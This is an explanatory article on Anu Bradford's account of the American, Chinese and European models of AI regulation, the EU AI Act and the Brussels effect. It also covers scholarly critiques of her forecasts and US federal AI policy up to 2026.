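# Anu Bradford's "The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence": the European, American and Chinese models

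## What does Bradford's essay argue?

"The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" is an essay by Anu Bradford about how the United States, China and the European Union govern AI, and whose approach other countries are likely to follow. The magazine Foreign Affairs published it on its website in 2023, on 27 June according to Bradford's CV. Bradford is a professor at Columbia Law School, where she directs the European Legal Studies Center. In a 2012 article she coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, through the choices of companies or the laws of other governments, and in 2020 she expanded the idea into a book. The 2023 essay applies the idea to AI and previews her next book, *Digital Empires*, which Oxford University Press published three months after the essay.

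ChatGPT had then been out for seven months. On 14 June the European Parliament had approved its negotiating position on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, according to *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) by the data protection federation EFDPO. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported 499 votes for and 28 against, with 93 abstentions. China's internet regulator had published draft rules on generative AI in April. The US government had issued only voluntary guidance. This worried Bradford, who was writing for American readers. She thought the United States should not stand by while China and Europe set the rules for everyone.

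Much of the essay concerns the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Bradford wrote. The final law sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission, which proposed it, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, with limited exceptions, real-time facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems include those that sort CVs, score exams, assess credit or examine visa applications, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. Before selling one, a provider must assess its risks, use good-quality data, keep documentation and arrange for human oversight. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties on transparency and copyright,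 and those with the most capable or widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most other AI, including spam filters and video games, faces no new obligations. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, but it applies in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

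### The three models

Bradford calls the American approach the market-driven model. In Foreign Affairs, she describes it as aiming to promote innovation, free speech and a free internet, mainly through self-regulation by companies. The case for self-regulation is that governments make markets less efficient and threaten liberty. For AI, she adds that the United States also wants to stay ahead of China in technology and military power. Her example is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released on 4 October 2022. The National Law Review counts five principles in it, including testing before deployment and safeguards against discriminatory algorithms. Bradford objects that companies could adopt or ignore these principles as they liked. The document's disclaimer supports her point, describing the text as non-binding and stating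 that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy".

Bradford calls China's approach the state-driven model. The government wants to make the country the leading technological power and to use technology to strengthen the Communist Party's hold on society. To those ends, it subsidises companies, censors and monitors the internet, and in recent years has cracked down on tech giants that grew too powerful. Bradford argues that facial recognition helps the government keep control, but that a chatbot may produce new text faster than censors can review it. She therefore sees China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and its April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, as attempts to have the technology without the political risk.

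The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), fits that reading well. It required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values" and barred it from calling for the subversion of state power. A company offering a chatbot would be responsible as the producer of whatever the chatbot wrote, and would have to submit a security assessment before opening it to the public and collect users' real identities. If the chatbot produced forbidden content, the company would have three months to retrain the model to prevent a recurrence. The draft also prohibited discrimination and protected personal data, which Bradford's summary leaves out. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the final version, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), on 13 July, sixteen days after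 her essay came out.

In the European, rights-driven model, the government intervenes to protect fundamental rights, democratic institutions and a fair distribution of the gains from technology, on the view that companies cannot decide such things alone. As evidence, Bradford cites three binding laws and the draft AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects privacy, the Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms to protect competition, and the Digital Services Act makes platforms answer for the content they host. She says the EU was "on the verge" of adopting the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but adoption was much further off than this suggests. According to the Council of the EU's chronology, the member states agreed their position only on 6 December 2022, and the deal with Parliament took another year. She is right that ChatGPT disrupted the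 drafting, since the law had to deal with a system that people could use for almost anything. In May 2023 two parliamentary committees backed "tailor-made regimes" for general-purpose AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

In an excerpt from her book on the website ProMarket, Bradford writes that each model contains parts of the others, and that the differences become clear when a government has to make a hard trade-off. American officials then tend to limit intervention, Chinese officials to protect the state, and European officials to prioritize the rights of users. Because the models describe these tendencies, a single law that goes the other way does not refute them.

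### Why Europe's model could spread furthest

Bradford then forecasts the models' influence abroad. She writes in Foreign Affairs that other governments are looking for guidance on AI legislation, and that some will settle for American-style voluntary standards because they want growth and because a fast-changing technology is hard to regulate. But she thinks the American model is losing its appeal. It has produced great wealth, but also abuse of market power (her example is Google's dominance in advertising technology), disinformation and the exploitation of personal data. Foreign governments have responded by trying to take back control of their digital markets. Americans have also become more critical of the companies. *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, Bradford's essay of September 2023, cites a 2020 survey in which 72% of US adults said that social media companies had too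 much power and influence in politics. Nearly all of this evidence concerns search engines and social networks. Bradford assumes that the resentment will extend to AI developers, although by mid-2023 they had had little time to provoke any.

China offers authoritarian governments an alternative model. Through the Digital Silk Road, its programme of building digital infrastructure abroad, Chinese companies supply networks and AI surveillance tools to governments that admire its combination of thriving technology and political control. But Bradford argues that censorship limits the data on which Chinese developers can train their models, and that this is partly why China lagged behind the United States in generative AI, so its admirers may come to see that strict control has drawbacks. A few months later, in a Tech Policy Press conversation about her book *Digital Empires*, she told Hendrix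 (2023) that China had shown the world that "you don't need to be free to innovate". The two statements are compatible if censorship hurts chatbots in particular, and the essay does confine its point to "this class of digital technology", but they suggest different conclusions about how attractive the Chinese model will remain.

Bradford considers the American model too permissive for democracies and the Chinese model too restrictive. She presents the European model as a "Goldilocks" alternative that checks corporate power and protects rights. She names Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea as countries that were already moving away from the market-driven American model and copying European digital rules.

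Finally, Bradford argues that EU law can shape products even in countries that don't copy it, because large companies often apply EU rules to their whole business rather than follow several standards. She writes that AI developers who train on European data will come under the AI Act even outside Europe, and that to escape it they would have to build new algorithms without those data. She also mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, threatened in May 2023 to pull ChatGPT out of the EU and withdrew the threat within days. Her forecast therefore relies on two groups, foreign legislators and multinational companies, and Europe could keep its influence through one even if the other stopped adopting its rules.

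### What Washington might do, and what it would cost

Early in the Foreign Affairs essay, Bradford calls comprehensive AI regulation in the United States a distant prospect because of dysfunction in Congress and the fear of losing ground in technology. Later she adds lobbying by tech companies as another obstacle. But she also gives three reasons why the country might regulate after all, and along European lines. Domestic support for regulation was reaching a tipping point, with Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joining legislators and the public in asking for rules. American officials might also prefer to write standards jointly with the EU, since the Brussels effect would otherwise bring European rules into the American market without giving them a say. Finally, the United States and the EU both worried about China's growing influence, which gave them a motive to agree.

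The argument from China is the weakest of these, because Bradford also uses the rivalry with China to explain why Washington leaves its AI companies alone. Her answer depends on how American leaders see that rivalry. If they see a contest of democracies against autocracies, as President Biden's administration increasingly described it, the case for cooperation with Europe is "overwhelming". But the rivalry is a reason for fewer rules if they see a race to build the most powerful technology, and the essay leaves that possibility open.

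Bradford concedes that European dominance would have drawbacks. Some foreigners would welcome EU protections, but others might accuse the EU of "regulatory imperialism" because its rules could slow innovation and growth everywhere and keep other governments from regulating AI according to their own values. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, Bradford gives the EU's answer that it regulates only its own market and that companies extend the rules elsewhere voluntarily. She does not fully accept this, because in practice the Brussels effect overrides less demanding rules that other democracies may have chosen deliberately.

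She also acknowledged to Hendrix that the EU had enforced the GDPR poorly and that compliance had cost small companies relatively more than large ones, which left big tech companies even stronger. She blames Europe's shortage of tech giants on problems that repealing the GDPR or the AI Act would not fix: a market still divided by language and national law, scarce venture capital, bankruptcy rules that punish failure, and a weaker record in attracting talent from abroad. She rejects the common view that regulation explains the shortage.

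### What *Digital Empires* adds

The essay is mostly about governments, while Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023) gives companies a much larger part. Bradford uses "digital empire" as a metaphor for a power that spreads its model by exporting its companies, technology or rules. The United States does so through the private power of its tech companies, China through infrastructure and the EU through regulation. One country can be under the influence of all three at once, with American platforms running on Chinese networks under European-style laws.

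Bradford divides the resulting conflicts into two kinds. "Horizontal" battles are between governments, as when the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. "Vertical" battles are between a government and the companies it is trying to regulate. China has an advantage in vertical battles. When its regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba a record $2.8 billion, Bradford recounts, the company accepted the penalty "with sincerity" the same day, whereas American and European regulators can expect long court cases. The two kinds of conflict also limit each other. Companies depend on foreign markets and the three economies depend on one another, so governments escalate and then back off. Leblond's review *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires* (2024) quotes her conclusion that the conflict will be persistent but "ultimately manageable", with neither an all-out tech war nor a lasting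 truce.

Bradford's boldest prediction is that countries will choose mainly between the European and Chinese models, whereas most commentary treats the digital world as a contest between the United States and China. She expects democracies that give up on the American model to adopt the European one, and authoritarian governments that do so to adopt the Chinese one. The United States would then have to side with the EU or accept China's growing influence. Leblond points out that the book nonetheless has no chapter on conflict between the EU and China. He also suspects some wishful thinking about the United States, and asks what would happen if Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Hendrix asked Bradford much the same question in October 2023. Bradford expected the hard line on China to continue and policy to become less predictable, and she thought that cooperation with Europe might partly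 break down.

In *Review of Anu Bradford, Digital Empires*, Mishra (2024) interprets Bradford's book as arguing that the European model *should* win among democracies, which is different from predicting that it will. Bradford told Hendrix that liberal democracy could lose either to China in the horizontal battle or to the tech companies in the vertical one.

### The predictions

Forecast and recommendation run together in the Foreign Affairs essay as well, and a good many of its forecasts come with a "may" attached. In a form that events could bear out or refute, they are:

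1. The EU will finish the AI Act by about the end of 2023, and it will be the world's first comprehensive AI regulation.
2. Governments outside Europe, including those of Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, will go on moving from the market-driven model towards European-style rules, although some will choose voluntary guidance.
3. AI companies will extend the AI Act's requirements to their business outside the EU, even where no other government has copied the law.
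4. The United States may abandon its hands-off approach and adopt AI rules closer to the EU's, perhaps as joint standards.
5. Censorship will hold back Chinese generative AI, which may make the state-driven model less attractive to other governments.
6. Demand for Chinese surveillance technology will keep growing, and the United States and the EU will struggle to curb it.

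## How could EU rules govern AI outside Europe?

EU rules can change what an AI company does outside Europe in three ways, which people often call the "Brussels effect" without distinguishing between them. An EU law may itself apply to foreign companies. Companies may follow the law in places where it does not apply, which is the de facto Brussels effect. Other governments may pass laws influenced by it, which is the de jure Brussels effect. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has worked in all three ways.

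An American online shop with customers in France must follow the GDPR when it handles their data, because the law covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. The de facto effect begins when the shop gives its customers in Ohio the same rights, which the law does not require. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler gives the familiar example of cookie consent requests, which many websites now show to visitors everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2019 count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users the rights both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. The effect was therefore real, but a large minority of sites withheld at least one of those rights from Americans. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*,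 names California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020 as examples of the de jure effect.

Graham Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* adds that the de jure effect can happen indirectly, when the EU gets its rules into international agreements or technical standards that other countries then write into their own law.

EU rules are more durable abroad when a government has copied them into its own law than when companies follow them voluntarily. A copied law stays in force until it is repealed, but a company can stop following EU rules as soon as making a separate product for other markets becomes cheaper.

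### Bradford's conditions for the de facto effect

The de facto effect is the original part of the theory. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU could export its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other governments. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five necessary conditions for this.

The EU's market must be so large that few global companies can forgo it. The EU must also have the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules for that market, and the political will to make them strict. Strictness matters because a company that meets the most demanding standard will usually meet laxer ones too, unless another country's rules contradict the EU's and no single product can satisfy both. Fourth, the target of the rules must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot easily move away. Investors can move their capital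 elsewhere when financial regulation tightens, but European consumers stay in Europe, so a company that wants to sell to them must follow EU rules.

Finally, the product or conduct must be indivisible, meaning that the company finds it impractical or too expensive to behave differently in different markets. Bradford says this condition is the most important to her analysis. Sometimes the obstacle is legal, as with a global merger, which two companies cannot complete in one country and call off in another. With data privacy it is often technical, because engineers build the protections into the design of a service. Sometimes it is economic, because a company that made several versions would lose the savings of producing one on a large scale. Some companies also prefer a single standard to protect their reputation, since they do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better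 treatment.

### How a company would decide

Siegmann and Anderljung break the company's problem into two decisions, whether to stay in the EU and whether to sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere. A simplified version needs four quantities:

- *P* is the company's profit in the EU before it spends anything on compliance.
- *C* is the cost of making a version that complies with EU rules.
- *F* is the cost of keeping a second, non-compliant version for other markets, including the duplicated engineering and testing.
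- *V* is what the company loses by selling the compliant version everywhere, because it costs more to run or because some customers outside the EU like it less.

Compared with leaving the EU, staying with one worldwide version earns the company *P* − *C* − *V*, and staying with two versions earns it *P* − *C* − *F*. It therefore stays if *P* is greater than *C* plus the smaller of *F* and *V*, and it sells one version worldwide if *V* is below *F*. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of euros, that *P* is 30, *C* is 10 and *V* is 5:

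| Cost of a second version (*F*) | Gain from one version worldwide | Gain from two versions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 12 | One version: a de facto Brussels effect |
| 0.5 | 15 | 19.5 | Two versions: no effect outside the EU |

The EU market and the EU rules are the same in both rows. A large market keeps the company in Europe, but market size alone does not make it apply EU rules elsewhere.

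The size of the other markets also matters, because *V* grows with the company's sales outside the EU, while much of *F* is a fixed cost. If those sales doubled and *V* rose to 10, the company in the first row would switch to two versions. *V* can also be negative. If customers in other countries take EU compliance as a sign of quality, the company gains by selling them the compliant version, even if a second version would cost nothing. A company can make this calculation separately for each duty, so it could apply some parts of the AI Act worldwide and others only in Europe.

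Sam Altman's threat in May 2023 concerned only whether OpenAI would stay in Europe. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* quotes him as saying at University College London that OpenAI would comply if it could and would otherwise "cease operating", because "there are technical limits to what's possible". In the terms used above, he was warning that *C* might exceed *P*, or that compliance might be impossible at any cost. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023).

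OpenAI's engineering cannot have changed much in two days. Altman may have been bargaining, or he may have expected *C* to fall, since he had told Reuters he had heard that the draft would "get pulled back". Bradford's essay links the reversal to criticism from European lawmakers, which *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (Reuters, 2023) covered. Under any of these explanations, the episode is decent evidence that OpenAI could not easily give up the European market. But OpenAI could have stayed in Europe and sold a different ChatGPT everywhere else, so the example, which Bradford calls "telling", is not evidence about whether EU rules spread.

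### Two forecasts from the draft law

Siegmann and Anderljung published their report in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. They based their forecast of how companies would respond to the law on the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which might still change substantially.

They adapt Bradford's conditions into five factors: favourable market properties, strict rules, regulatory capacity, inelastic demand and supply both inside and outside the EU, and the cost of differentiation, which is the cost of selling an EU-compliant version in the EU and another version elsewhere. The first factor covers market size, but also requires multinational companies, preferably only a few, to carry the rules abroad. EU chemicals rules spread because the industry is global, whereas EU rules for the metal industry did not, because most metal companies sell in a single region.

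Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, but the strict part of the AI Act covers much less. They cite the Commission's estimate that only 5 to 15% of the EU market would count as high-risk, and many of those systems are for governments, which tend to buy locally. The Commission expected compliance to add at most 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, although a study it commissioned gave estimates as high as 17%.

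Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected a partial de facto effect. They thought it most likely for products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and machinery, followed by some software for managing workers, some legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought it unlikely for credit scoring, education and law enforcement, because those markets are regional. They expected companies to extend the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity beyond the EU. They did not expect the bans to spread this way, since a ban leaves no compliant product to sell. The effect might or might not reach general-purpose models. If a developer had to change the model early, for example in its initial training, keeping a second version would mean maintaining two separate systems, and *F* would be high.

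They also describe four channels for the de jure effect:

1. Governments may copy the EU's law as a blueprint because they expect it to serve their own goals.
2. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies, such as the standards organisation ISO.
3. Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on local competitors.
4. The EU may make trade or other benefits conditional on equivalent rules.

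Siegmann and Anderljung thought the blueprint channel might matter most, if the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems became the accepted standard for responsible developers. They were more doubtful about lobbying. It has often spread American and Californian rules, but they found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, that had demonstrably spread that way. They considered the conditional channel implausible for the AI Act. According to Crum, other countries were keen to meet the GDPR's standards to keep data flowing to and from the EU. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, which makes the GDPR a weaker precedent for it.

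Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that companies may also lobby against EU-style laws if they find them too burdensome or can avoid them by selling different versions of their products outside the EU. Some governments may lack the expertise to apply such a law, and others may want to write their own.

Engler published his forecast in June 2022, two months before Siegmann and Anderljung published theirs. He examined how each provision of the draft would fit the way companies build AI. He expected a strong effect for AI inside regulated products, because a second production line with its own safety tests is expensive. But he thought foreign companies and governments would have a say in the detailed rules, because the draft left those to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones.

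Engler's example of a connected platform is LinkedIn. Its algorithms for placing job ads and finding candidates learn from a single worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to change them for Europeans only. Engler expected LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, to apply much of the AI Act everywhere and then to resist conflicting laws in other countries. By contrast, a developer that builds a separate hiring model for each client and country might keep automatic logs for all its models, because the code already exists, but he saw little reason for it to pay for careful data cleaning or human oversight where no regulator would check. He expected chatbot disclosure to spread across websites because a short notice costs almost nothing, but he considered this a minor change and thought that apps made for a single country might leave the notice out.

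In both forecasts, the effects are strong for regulated products and weak for local systems and for the bans, and cheap, reusable procedures spread further than duties that cost money for every new system. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Siegmann and Anderljung count any spread of EU rules as a Brussels effect and allow for degrees, while Engler asks whether the EU can set a worldwide standard on its own, which is a much stricter test.

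The substantive disagreement is about *F* and *V* for software. Engler thinks code is easy to vary, so *F* is usually low outside the big platforms. Siegmann and Anderljung think deep changes could make *F* high, and that customers willing to pay for trustworthiness could make *V* low or negative. For chatbot notices, both are close to zero, which is probably why Engler predicts broad adoption and Siegmann and Anderljung predict only a weak effect.

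The law has also changed since the two forecasts were made. Engler's examples of regulated products include planes and cars, but the AI Act leaves these almost entirely to their own sectoral laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery into the same group, with equivalent requirements to follow in the machinery rules. It also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Regulated products, where both forecasts placed the clearest effect, will therefore be among the last categories in which the forecasts can be tested.

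### Does European training data bring a developer under the AI Act?

Bradford's claim that training on European data brings foreign developers under the AI Act does not fit the final law.

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems professionally, and to providers and professional users abroad if their system's output is used in the EU, as when a foreign company assesses medical risks for a European insurer. Whether the law applies does not depend on where the training data came from. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

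Where a model's training data comes from does not determine whether the AI Act applies. A Canadian company could train a model on European newspapers, sell it only in Canada and have no obligations under the Act, provided that nobody used the output in the EU. A competitor that trained only on Canadian text would still come under the Act as soon as it put its model on the European market.

Later amendments do not explain the mismatch. Siegmann and Anderljung had described the 2021 draft in similar terms, and the Digital Omnibus changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the territorial tests. Bradford may have been thinking of the GDPR, which still applies alongside the AI Act and can bind foreign developers that use Europeans' personal data. Even if she had been right about the AI Act, her example would have shown that the law itself applies abroad. She uses it to illustrate the Brussels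 effect, which by her account depends on companies extending EU rules voluntarily.

### The AI Act as one experiment among several

Crum doubts that the EU will set the standard and proposes a different theory, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's experimentalist governance. It applies when many governments face the same problem and none knows what works. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to succeed. Their laws may converge over time, or stay different where their circumstances differ. Crum treats this and the Brussels effect as two points on a spectrum. Under experimentalist governance, the AI Act would still influence other countries, but the EU would also learn from them.

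Crum first argues that internet platforms are hard to divide because their value lies in a shared network, whereas customers can replace one AI model with another fairly easily. He therefore expects many AI suppliers, who can adapt their applications to each country. This is persuasive for much business software, and Engler would agree. It is less persuasive for cars and medical technology, which Crum also calls easy to differentiate. He supports this by quoting Engler's remark that many apps already differ by country, but Engler was writing about chatbots in smartphone apps and thought manufactured products were the hardest to vary. Crum's argument also applies better to applications than to the general-purpose models underneath them, because a developer may have good reason to train one model for the whole world.

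Crum's second argument is that the AI Act is too open-ended to copy. Apart from the bans and a few duties such as chatbot disclosure, it mostly prescribes procedures. Companies assess many of their own high-risk systems, and standards bodies fill in the details. The Act also combines two regulatory strategies, with national authorities supervising most high-risk systems and the Commission's AI Office supervising general-purpose models. Crum thinks other governments are unlikely to adopt this whole arrangement. Siegmann and Anderljung, by contrast, expected procedures such as risk management to be among the Act's most exportable parts. Both theories allow for a government borrowing a procedure without the institutions around it.

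*AI regulation* also predicts that the EU will fail to impose its rules on other countries, but argues that they have too much at stake to let it, whereas Crum expects governments to cooperate because they share concerns about safety and innovation. His theory would gain support if the EU revised its own law in light of foreign experience. The Digital Omnibus is a revision, but its stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules are domestic, mainly late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place.

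## Do the three powers really follow three different models?

Bradford's forecasts assume that other countries have three distinct models to choose from. The most thorough challenge to that assumption is *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq's 2025 review of her book *Digital Empires*. Huq admires the book's ambition and agrees that some EU rules spread. But he thinks Bradford exaggerates the difference between the United States and Europe, and that interests explain more of what governments do than she allows.

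### Huq's objections

Huq first complains that Bradford uses "convergence" for two different outcomes. Democracies might copy particular EU laws, or they might each regulate technology more in their own way. Her evidence that the American model has lost credibility supports only the second, because a government fed up with Facebook has a reason to write rules but not necessarily to copy the EU's. Huq's example is the Malabo Convention, an African Union treaty of 2014 that took effect in 2023. It combines cybersecurity, electronic transactions and data protection, mostly without following EU law, yet he suspects that a determined analyst could find enough similarities to credit the Brussels effect.

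Bradford answers that companies want one worldwide standard and will settle on the EU's. Huq asks why they would not settle on China's, given the size of the Chinese market. This is one of his weaker points, because he has just noted that many companies already sell separate products in China, and those companies have no need to apply Chinese rules anywhere else.

He also objects that Bradford treats the models as mutually exclusive, so that a country has to leave one to join another. China's Personal Information Protection Law resembles the GDPR and gives people some protection from companies, but it also serves the Communist Party. Huq cites research by the legal scholar Mark Jia, who found that the party used privacy law to calm public anger over the abuse of data and to present itself as the protector of privacy. Bradford accepts that the models overlap, and that China followed the GDPR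 only as far as it suited the party. But greater overlap makes it less meaningful to say that a country has switched models.

Huq's deeper disagreement is about causes. Bradford traces the models to economic theories, political ideologies and cultural identities, but Huq thinks she never shows how these ideas become policy in a system full of lobbies, agencies and elections. He also finds it odd that a few scandals at tech companies could change ideas deep enough to determine how a country regulates. Bradford could reply that most countries never held the American idea very firmly, but that would not explain why she thought the United States itself might change.

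The book also says little about smaller powers, which Huq says it either ignores or treats as followers. He disputes Bradford's claim that the EU's AI proposal was the first of its kind, because Singapore published a framework for AI governance in January 2019. That framework was voluntary, so her claim still holds if she meant binding law. *It’s Worth to Look Beyond the Empires* (Tuchtfeld, 2025), part of a symposium on the book in the *Heidelberg Journal of International Law*, makes the same objection with better examples. Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X, formerly Twitter, to take down posts worldwide and banned the platform when it refused to comply with removal orders. India built the India Stack, a set of open standards and software for digital identity and payments, and proposals for a "EuroStack" and a "Deutschland-Stack" now refer to it. Here Europeans are borrowing from India, which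 is easy to miss when looking only at the three empires.

Finally, Huq says that Bradford leaves out American military and financial power. The United States has a navy with global reach and can cut foreign banks off from the dollar. In 2012 it and the EU pressed SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions, into excluding Iranian banks. Huq doubts that European rules matter much compared with such power or with Chinese money, and he asks how likely a small country would be to choose a European privacy rule over Chinese subsidies. Bradford does discuss chip restrictions and Chinese infrastructure, but she doesn't explain when material power would override the appeal of a regulatory model.

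### How different are the United States and Europe?

Huq then compares what the three powers do with what they say. He argues that the American government has never left the digital economy to the market. Military spending built Silicon Valley, and federal tax credits and procurement helped Apple. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in incentives for making semiconductors, plus a 25% tax credit. American export controls also reach foreign companies whose products depend on American intellectual property.

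Huq points out that the EU's founding treaties of the 1950s were about economic integration and did not mention individual rights. The EU's court began reviewing EU measures for violations of fundamental rights only in 1969. Bradford concedes that EU law has long protected social media platforms from liability, much as American law does. European enforcement can also be weak. Huq cites a count by the privacy group noyb in which about 85% of complaints were still undecided five years after the GDPR took effect.

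Bradford argues that American subsidies are decentralised and so fit the country's market-driven approach. Huq finds this unpersuasive, but Bradford could give a better reply. Her models describe how governments regulate companies, and a government can pay a chipmaker billions without restricting AI developers. Export controls are harder for her to explain, because they forbid sales that companies would profit from.

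Huq does think China is different, because the state so often uses surveillance tools on the whole population for political control. American agencies have powerful surveillance tools too, and almost any government would claim China's aims of growth and social stability. But the Chinese state used surveillance this way long before the internet, which is why Huq finds Bradford's appeal to long-standing ideas most convincing in China's case.

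### Huq's alternative

Huq proposes replacing the three models with three alliances of officials and companies, each pursuing its own interests. In the American alliance, which he calls "digital political capitalism", tech companies depend on public money and the government depends on the companies for surveillance and influence abroad. In China's "party-state capitalism", only the companies are dependent, and the party controls them. Huq calls the EU a "regulatory simulacra state". It has few large tech companies to object to strict rules and little capacity to enforce them, so it can gain prestige from passing such rules while giving up little.

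He expects plenty of digital regulation from all three powers, often with similar effects because people everywhere have much the same worries. But he denies that this would amount to European leadership. He thinks governments will agree on the less important questions, and that conflict between the United States and China over energy, infrastructure and military power will limit agreement on the rest. He also doubts that the EU gains anything when another country copies its law.

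The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules fits Huq's view that the EU lacks the means to enforce them. The decision fits less well with his claim that strict rules cost the EU almost nothing, since the EU would then have had little reason to delay.

### Can anything count against a "central tendency"?

Bradford generally answers counterexamples by saying that she describes central tendencies, not pure types. Huq accepts that this makes her claim more plausible, but adds that it also makes the claim harder to test, because she can concede any contrary fact and keep the model.

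The claim that the three powers follow different models can be tested if one decides beforehand which facts matter. Bradford writes that the differences between the models become clear in hard trade-offs. By that criterion, a chip subsidy is a poor test of the market-driven model because it takes no freedom away from companies. A better test is whether the American government protects companies' freedom when that freedom conflicts with something else the government wants. If it regularly failed to, the label "market-driven" would be wrong, even if officials praised free markets.

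This supports Bradford's description of the three models better than it supports her forecast, because we cannot predict which laws Brazil or South Korea will adopt from how Washington usually resolves a trade-off.

### Is the AI Act rights-driven?

The label for Europe has a different problem, because the AI Act does not work like a law about rights. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, trace this to the limits of the EU's powers. The EU may legislate only where its member states have given it authority, which they have done for regulating the single market but not for protecting fundamental rights as such. The EU therefore based the AI Act mainly on its market powers and modelled it on product-safety law, such as the rules for toys and machinery.

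Product-safety law defines risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that may injure its operator, but less well for discrimination or loss of privacy, which can be hard to measure and can build up from many small acts that each seem harmless. The Act's open-ended requirements add to the difficulty because companies and private standards bodies decide what those requirements mean in practice, with little public involvement.

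Almada and Radu expect the AI Act to have a limited Brussels effect, and they worry that the spread of its rules could leave people's rights less well protected. Companies and their customers may take compliance with a famously strict law as proof that a system respects rights, and pay less attention to harms the law doesn't capture. Countries short of technical expertise may also copy the Act along with its gaps, although Almada and Radu think this less likely. Bradford, by contrast, treats the spread of EU rules as a race to the top.

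Their main example is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Its December 2023 draft set out principles for all AI systems, such as equality, privacy and human dignity, whereas the AI Act sorts systems by risk and leaves most of them alone. In November 2022 the EU's governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU. Under its draft instructions, the Commission was to steer the convention towards an approach compatible with the Act. Almada and Radu feared that the EU would thereby weaken a treaty that could have made up for the Act's shortcomings. Their fear was only partly justified, because the final convention, adopted in May 2024, kept the general principles but lets each country choose whether to apply them directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way.

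Reichman and Purnhagen (2025), who also contributed to the Heidelberg symposium, are less troubled by the method. In *Taking Empires Seriously*, they agree that "rights-driven" describes only part of EU digital law, much of which regulates risk. But they argue that risk regulation can protect rights when nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will violate them, and when the damage would be irreversible by the time there was proof. The final AI Act also contains some conventional rights provisions, including a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. "Rights-driven" is therefore a fair description of the Act's purpose, but copying the Act does not guarantee strong protection of rights.

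### The United States since 2023

American federal policy first moved towards Bradford's forecast, then away from it. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on the risks of AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office in January 2025. That July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026) explains that the plan directs agencies to look for rules that hinder AI, calls for the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations opened under Biden, and says that federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI regulations.

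The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating. It backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order that authorized the Justice Department to challenge state laws and directed the Commerce Department to block funds for states that adopt them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

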